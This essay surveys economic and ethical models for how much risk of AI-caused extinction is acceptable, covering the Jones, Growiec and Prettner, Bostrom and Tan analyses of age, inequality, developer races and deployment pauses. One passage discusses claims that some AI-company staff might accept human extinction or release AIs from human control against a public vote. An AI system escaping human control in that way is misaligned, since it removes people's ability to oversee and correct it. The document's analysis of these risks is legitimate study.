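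Their estimates of what safety is worth are less vulnerable to this because they use log utility, where a year of life is worth about 11 years' consumption. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year for ever to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, yet would accept a 45% risk rather than do without AI. These choices are consistent because the first assumes that the growth from AI is guaranteed. When consumption grows by 30% a year, it takes only about seven years to make up for losing 87.5% of it.

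### One person's death and everyone's death

Jones acknowledges that his planner treats a policy that kills 10% of people the same as one with a 10% chance of killing everybody, and that many people instinctively disagree. A utilitarian likewise ranks the town's independent risks and its shared accident equally.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, explain why even a person who isn't averse to catastrophes might care about the difference. Suppose someone faces a yearly risk m of dying alone and a yearly risk M of dying in an extinction. If she cares only about herself, she multiplies the value of each successive year by

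(1 − M)(1 − m)

and it makes no difference which risk kills her. If she cares equally about all her descendants, and the birth rate is b, the factor becomes

(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)

When births just replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1, so only M is left. Her children can enjoy what she doesn't live to enjoy, but nobody survives an extinction. With m at 1% and M at 0.1%, the selfish person discounts the future by about 1.1% a year and the other by only 0.1%. (From the point of view of her genes, children are only a partial replacement, since each carries half of them.)

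The "paradox" in the title is that people who learn that extinction is more likely should care less about the distant future, and so have less reason to invest in it. If M rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, a permanent yearly benefit is worth about nine-tenths less to the person who cares about her descendants. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will reduce the risk. This exception seems to cover most efforts to prevent extinction, so the paradox explains the neglect of pensions or forests better than the neglect of AI safety.

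Their work on p(doom) suggests that any extra weight people put on extinction would add to the discount rate. This doesn't work for an immediate danger, because raising the rate from 3% to 5% leaves the acceptable risk at 0.28%, although someone who especially dreads extinction should accept less.

### Three jobs for one number

The amount of risk a person would accept depends heavily on γ, but economists get different values when they infer it from different kinds of behaviour. Growiec and Prettner cite studies of risk-taking and saving that mostly put it above 1. Lashkari estimates it at between 0.3 and 0.8, based on how the value people place on their lives rises with income. In Jones's first model, a γ of 0.5 means that society should never turn the AI off, even though extinction then becomes practically certain, because the tiny chance of survival comes with ever greater wealth. This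 result is a good reason not to apply estimates from ordinary incomes to people thousands of times richer.

A deeper problem, which better data would not solve, is that the same parameter describes how quickly people become satiated, how averse they are to risk, and how much an evaluator who adds up utilities should mind inequality, even though these three can differ.

To separate satiation from attitudes to risk, suppose Ana and Ben agree that a person's welfare is 6 + log c, so that wealth is equally good for both. Ben is neutral about risk in welfare, so he would run Jones's AI for 40 years and accept the 33% chance of extinction. Ana's VNM utility is the square root of her welfare. The AI's first year would raise it by about 0.8% through growth but carry a 1% chance of reducing it to zero, so she would never turn the AI on. An economist could describe Ana by giving her a higher γ, but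 would then wrongly conclude that she benefits less from being rich.

The models leave out inequality by assuming that everyone has the same consumption. With γ at 2, Jones's planner accepts a 4% chance of extinction to make everybody 57% richer, which raises survivors' average utility from 6 to about 6.36. If everyone started equal but 1% of people took the whole gain, average utility would rise only to 6.01, and the risk would not be worth taking. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that they leave inequality aversion out of their calculations.

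In these models, everyone also faces the same danger and meets the same fate. The utilitarian, the ex ante egalitarian and an evaluator who follows Fleurbaey's rule all agree in such cases, so the models' results don't depend on whose view is used. But people differ in what they stand to gain, and Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on growth. With γ at 2, someone with half the average American's consumption would start the AI at any yearly risk below 4%, while someone with twice the average would do so only if the risk was below about 0.8%. Growiec and Prettner add that the decision may fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose public behaviour suggests that they mind the risk much less than most people do.

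## How does the verdict on AI change when the people exposed differ?

If an AI catastrophe killed a 70-year-old and a 30-year-old, the older person might lose ten years of life and the younger one fifty. Models with one representative person leave out this difference. When an evaluator has to set one limit on the risk for both people, the aggregation rules give very different answers.

### One risk for the old and the young

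In an invented example, half the population is aged 70 with 10 years left to live, and the other half is aged 30 with 50 years left. Deploying an advanced AI kills everyone immediately with probability p, and otherwise leaves everyone with exactly 100 years to live.

An old person who values every year of life equally expects 100(1 − p) years with the AI and 10 without it, so he would accept any p up to 0.90. A young person expects 50 years without it, so he would accept any p up to 0.50. An evaluator who adds up the years of one old and one young person compares 200(1 − p) with 60, so she would accept any p up to 0.70. If p is 0.6, she deploys the AI even though the young half of the population would expect to live longer without it.

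Her limit depends on the size of each group. If nine in ten people were young, the average person would have 46 years left, and the limit would fall to 0.54. An ex ante contractualist would ignore group sizes, because she compares only the strongest complaints. Without the AI, each old person loses 100(1 − p) − 10 expected years. With it, each young person loses 50 − 100(1 − p). The two losses are equal when p is 0.70, however few old people there are.

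Now suppose the young are cautious and value years by their square root. The AI gives a young person an expected utility of 10(1 − p), which is as good as a sure 100(1 − p)² years. Left to themselves, the young would accept a risk of only 0.29. A generalised utilitarian observer, who uses a different φ for each person, converts each expected utility back into years. She deploys the AI if

100(1 − p) + 100(1 − p)² ≥ 60

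which puts her limit at about 0.58. Respecting the caution of the young lowers the limit by 0.12, but still leaves it at twice what they would accept.

An evaluator who gives priority to the worse off might move the limit in either direction. Suppose everyone is risk neutral again, and she takes the square root of each person's remaining years:

| | Value without the AI | Value with the AI | Limit on p |
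|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | √10 + √50 = 10.23 | 2√(100(1 − p)) | 0.74 |
| Equally distributed equivalent | (10.23 / 2)² = 26.2 | 100(1 − p) | 0.74 |
| Usual ex post | 10.23 | 20(1 − p) | 0.49 |

The old are worst off by this measure, and they have the most to gain and the least to lose, so the first two rules allow more risk than a plain sum does. These two rules agree because the AI would give everyone the same fate. The usual ex post rule adds caution about risk, so if p were 0.495, the evaluator would reject an AI that both the old and the young want.

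She could instead look at whole lives. Without the AI, everyone dies at 80. If it succeeds, the old live to 170 and the young to 130. If it fails, the old die at 70 and the young at 30.

| | Value without the AI | Value with the AI | Limit on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 2√80 = 17.89 | √(70 + 100(1 − p)) + √(30 + 100(1 − p)) | 0.69 |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 80 | 149.3(1 − p) + 47.9p | 0.68 |
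| Usual ex post | 17.89 | 24.44(1 − p) + 13.84p | 0.62 |

In the second row, a life of 170 years and a life of 130 years are together as good as two lives of 149.3 years, and lives of 70 and 30 years are together as good as two lives of 47.9 years. The third row uses the sums of the square roots.

The limits are now below 0.70 because priority goes to the young. Everyone is equally well off without the AI, but with it the young have the shorter lives whether it succeeds or fails. A utilitarian's limit stays at 0.70 because adding the years people have already lived changes both sides of her comparison equally.

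An evaluator who considered only the worst-off group's expected years would accept a risk of 0.90 if she counted remaining years, and 0.50 if she counted whole lives. So for someone who cares a lot about inequality, the choice of measure can matter more than the choice between ex ante and ex post.

### Bostrom's argument for moving quickly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes similar calculations for the real world's population. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive today will die fairly soon without some great medical advance.

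His analysis is person-affecting: it counts only the interests of people who already exist, which excludes future generations. He also sets aside several stranger questions, such as whether digital minds matter morally.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, it cures ageing and keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would mean living another 1,400 years on average. Launching it at once therefore raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. The general formula is

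limit = 1 − (q₀ × years left without it) / (q₁ × years left if it succeeds)

where q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. It gives these limits:

| | Quality of life unchanged | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years if it succeeds | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 60 years if it succeeds | 33% | 67% | 93% |

The 97% limit thus depends mostly on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives without improving their quality of life, the limit would be 33%.

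But society could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, and meanwhile people keep dying. It is worth waiting as long as another year of safety work saves more expected life than another year of ordinary deaths destroys. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is today's yearly death rate of 1/40, m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400, and r is the speed of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should come when the risk reaches 19%. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that a launch is already best at 69%. If it falls by 90% a year, the best launch risk is about 1%, but even from a starting risk of 50% it takes less than two years to get there.

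He then discounts future years at a rate of 3% and assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good. He also assumes that extra years matter less to people who already have many, so doubling a person's discounted, quality-adjusted years makes them only about 1.67 times as valuable. The table applies his formulas to a risk that falls by 10% a year, adding these three complications one at a time.

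| Risk at the start | Best delay, counting years | With discounting | And a better life | And diminishing value of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

The delays in the last column are only slightly longer than those for someone who is neutral about years. If the risk starts at 50%, the launch still comes when the chance of killing everyone is 21%.

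Bostrom expects safety to improve rapidly for some weeks or months once developers have a working system, because they can then study and test it directly. After that, he expects slower progress. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is therefore what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building a working system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment.

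Deciding when to launch based on test results can work better than fixing the date in advance. In his model of testing, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%, and the probability of failing equals the risk at the time. Just before the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%, so a sensible developer launches sooner after passes and later after failures.

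### Who is worse off, and who can afford to wait?

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off shortens the best delay for AI, because sick, old and poor people have less to lose and more to gain. Many of the sick and old would also die before the odds improved.

In his waiting model, the old and the young disagree about how long to wait. Suppose the yearly death rate is 1 in 10 for the old and 1 in 50 for the young, so that they still have 10 and 50 years left on average. Suppose also that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If success brings 1,400 more years, the best delay is about four months for the old and 11 years for the young. An evaluator who adds up their expected years would wait 3.8 years.

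Bostrom discusses several ways to decide which group is worse off without superintelligence. In the table, the evaluator divides each person's expected years by the square root of the measure she chooses.

| Measure | The old | The young | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No priority | | | 3.8 years |
| Years left | 10 | 50 | 2.0 years |
| Years already lived | 70 | 30 | 5.1 years |
| Total lifespan | 80 | 80 | 3.8 years |

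He rejects the third row's measure with an example about two people, aged 10 and 20, who both have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have a stronger claim just because he has lived for less time. Under total lifespan, the two have equal claims, which seems right.

In rich countries, giving priority to people with the shortest total lifespans may also favour an earlier launch. Bostrom suggests that if medicine keeps improving at recent rates, people who are now about 80 have the shortest expected total lifespans. Children would benefit from decades of medical progress, and centenarians have already lived longer than a newborn can expect to. High infant mortality makes the pattern harder to predict in poor countries.

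However, all these weights depend only on how people would fare without superintelligence. They do not reflect that a failed launch would kill the young at 30 and the old at 70. This difference is why the limit for whole lives was below 0.70 even though everyone would otherwise have died at 80. The weights also leave out that the old would no longer be badly off after a success. If the evaluator takes the square root of the years that each group can expect under each plan, the best delay is 3.45 years, much closer to the utilitarian's 3.8 than to 2.0. Priority for people with few years left therefore favours an earlier launch, but the effect can be small.

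A different view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" stance, supports a much longer wait. It holds that dying before about 70 is bad, but living far beyond that adds little. Taken strictly, this would reduce the acceptable risk in the original example to zero. The old have already had their 70 years and the young will reach 70 without the AI, so deployment could only prevent the young from reaching that age.

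He replies that extra years seem less valuable now because old age often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence against the view that late years are worthless, but weaker evidence on whether a ninth century of life matters as much as a fourth decade.

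### Rich and poor countries

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries wouldn't necessarily prefer a longer wait just because their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The gap in average remaining years is much narrower, but people in poor countries still have fewer years left. Poor people also have less to lose because their quality of life is lower. He concludes that giving priority to the poor is another reason to move faster.

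This assumes that they share in the benefits. Suppose, exaggerating the gap, that people in a poor country have 30 years left to live and the same number of people in a rich country have 50. As before, deployment kills everyone with probability p. If it succeeds, it might give everyone 100 years, or give the rich 100 and leave the poor with 30.

| | Everyone gets 100 years | Only the rich do |
|---|---|---|
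| Utilitarian limit on p | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Ex ante limit with square roots | 0.61 | 0.34 |

Giving priority to the worse off slightly raises the limit on acceptable risk when everyone benefits, but lowers it when only the rich benefit, because the poor then face the danger without gaining anything and wouldn't accept any risk themselves. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of a country that leads in AI might gain more than others, but he leaves this out of his analysis. This possibility seems too important to omit from an argument that appeals to the interests of the poor.

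People's willingness to gamble can also be a reason to help them in a safer way. If ordinary medicine gave the 70-year-olds in the first example another ten years, the utilitarian limit would fall from 0.70 to 0.65, and the ex ante limit with priority for those with few years left would fall from 0.74 to 0.67. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing, or even a firm prospect of them, could justify a much longer wait.

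### People and wishes that the model leaves out

The most serious objection to the model is that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Even a modest concern for them changes the result. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, counting only years of life favours a delay of 9.4 years, which leaves a 19% risk at launch. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait 19.6 years, which would reduce that risk to about 6%.

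Bostrom doesn't claim that only existing people matter. He points out that his own earlier work, which counted future people, found that very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely. He has told critics that the person-affecting view is one part of a more plausible moral outlook and is worth studying separately, and that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But governments' neglect of the future is no evidence that an impartial evaluator should neglect it too, and advice about when to launch would have to include the rest of that moral outlook.

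Critics also object that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to flourish and humanity to continue, and some want to go on living in a world they understand. Bostrom expects the effects of concern for family to roughly cancel out, because a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers. If the old get priority, concern for their younger relatives slightly favours waiting.

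That addresses the worry about relatives better than the wish for humanity to continue. A longer life for one living person does not make up for an extinction that another dreads, and no other benefit in the calculation offsets that dread.

Another criticism starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. His first model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. The second policy sounds monstrous, and critics ask why the first should be any better. If we care about future generations, the first is worse, because the 3% who survive the second could rebuild.

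He has replied that the first model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing most people would leave the survivors and the victims extremely unequal. An evaluator who follows Fleurbaey's rule would agree about the inequality. If each survivor gets 1,400 years, she values the shared gamble at 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have now. If she uses square roots to account for inequality, she values the certain death of 97% of people at only 1.26 years. She can therefore accept the gamble and reject the certain deaths, but only if she counts it as an advantage that everyone would live or die together.

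### A few people who choose for everyone

These calculations all assume that an impartial evaluator sets the limit. If a few bold leaders decide instead, as Growiec and Prettner expect, humanity might act as if it were less cautious than the average person, or even as if it liked risk.

Growiec and Prettner note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all mentioned chances of disaster of about 10 to 25% and have kept developing AI. But their conduct is weak evidence of how much they mind the danger, because someone who dreads a catastrophe might still go ahead if they thought a rival would develop AI if they didn't.

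Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines this situation. Two developers race to deploy an AI worth V. Deployment costs I, the AI is safe with probability π, and if it isn't safe, each developer suffers a loss of D. If the winner takes everything, the two developers' expected payoffs are

- first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from ruin is the same in both lines, so a developer comparing them can ignore it and will deploy whenever πV is greater than I.

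For example, suppose deployment costs 1, the chance of safety is 80%, and each developer loses 100 in the event of ruin. The developers will race to deploy an AI worth anything over 1.25. A developer with no rival would wait until it was worth 26.25, and a planner who counted both developers' losses would wait until it was worth 51.25. If each developer's loss from ruin were 1,000 instead of 100, a developer with no rival would wait for a value of 251.25, but racing developers would still deploy at 1.25. Tan calls the range of values in which racing developers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

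The race to deploy gets worse if each developer thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose each puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 79%. If ruin counts as a loss of 100, that one-percentage-point difference is worth 1, which equals the cost of deployment, so each would be willing to deploy even an AI with no other value. The more a developer fears the catastrophe, the more this belief encourages it to hurry.

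Tan leaves the case of unequal exposure to later work, but part of the answer follows from the payoffs. A developer's own loss from ruin still cancels out even if its rival would lose more or less. Unequal exposure would change the planner's total but would not slow the race. The planner counts only the two developers. If they are companies, and everyone else would suffer too, the gap between what they do and what they should do is far larger.

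The result depends on each developer being sure that the other will deploy if it doesn't. If there is only a 50% chance of that, waiting halves the expected loss from ruin, and in the example a developer should hold back until the AI is worth 13.75. Even a 10% chance that the rival would hold back raises this threshold from 1.25 to 3.75. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two countries haven't yet begun to race and can both choose restraint if ruin would be worse for them than winning would be good. So the size of the catastrophe can still deter people who have some reason to trust each other.

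### Whose values do AI companies bring to the decision?

Even a developer without rivals might value the outcome differently from the people exposed to the risk. In September 2026, AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* argued that total utilitarians have too much influence at AI companies. A total utilitarian wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. If AIs could be conscious and far happier than people, a future full of AIs might have a larger total than any human future. A total utilitarian might then risk human extinction to bring about that future, or release AIs from human control after the public had voted to keep them under control.

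The essay cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that another 5% accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. These figures are guesses, not survey results. The essay also points to friendships and marriages between company staff and leading figures in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, but we can infer little from such ties about what risks anyone would take. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

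The forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, which attributes the essay to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, calls it well informed and says that effective altruists must be ready to answer it. One answer is that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't prove a principle wrong. Impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, a conclusion they too would have hated.

Eigenism, an alternative proposed in AI Frontiers, holds that we should care more about others the more closely we are connected to them. This would protect humanity against replacement by AIs, but it is a poor guide for someone who imposes risks on the whole world. A developer in California could use it to justify giving less weight to people in distant countries, who already have the least say. Defenders of impartiality add that it could excuse favouring one's own sex or race.

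Also, not all utilitarian views carry this danger. A total utilitarian who doubts that AIs can be happy, or who thinks that an AI that killed everyone would probably create nothing of value, has an overwhelming reason to prevent extinction. She would accept far less risk than Bostrom's calculation for existing people allows. The limit on acceptable risk depends on whom the decision-maker counts and what she believes would replace them.

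### Setting a limit on deployment

Tan proposes changing developers' incentives by requiring them to deposit capital with an independent body before deployment. A developer that deployed without a safety certificate would forfeit the deposit, whether or not any harm followed. In the model, a racing developer becomes as careful as the planner if the penalty for unsafe deployment is twice each developer's loss from ruin. Nobody could deposit that much when the risk is the end of the world, so the scheme is better suited to survivable disasters, though Tan argues that a smaller deposit would still discourage some reckless launches.

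The developers could also agree to share the prize. In the example with a ruin cost of 100, the race stops being premature if the loser gets about 49% of the AI's value. Inspecting computing hardware would help while both sides were far from finishing, but near the end it could backfire, because a developer who learned it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize.

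Bostrom compares three kinds of pause:

- The leading developer could use up its lead on extra safety work. This needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up, but he thinks current leads last only a few months.
- A government could forbid deployment, or allow it only after the system meets a safety standard. This could last longer, but the standard would be hard to write, and an exemption for national security might push the work into the military.
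- Countries could agree on a ban. With strict enforcement, no developer could simply move elsewhere, but the ban might become permanent or require oppressive surveillance.

The choice also determines whose attitude to risk sets the limit. In the first case it is the developer's, and in the others it is that of officials, who may answer to some of the people exposed but rarely to all of them. Even with a safety certificate, somebody still has to decide how much risk is low enough.

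A regulator might decide that no large group should face a gamble it would refuse. In the example with cautious young people, this rule limits the risk to 29%. If the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, it would take about five years to reach that limit. By then, about 40% of the old people, whose yearly death rate is 1 in 10, would have died.
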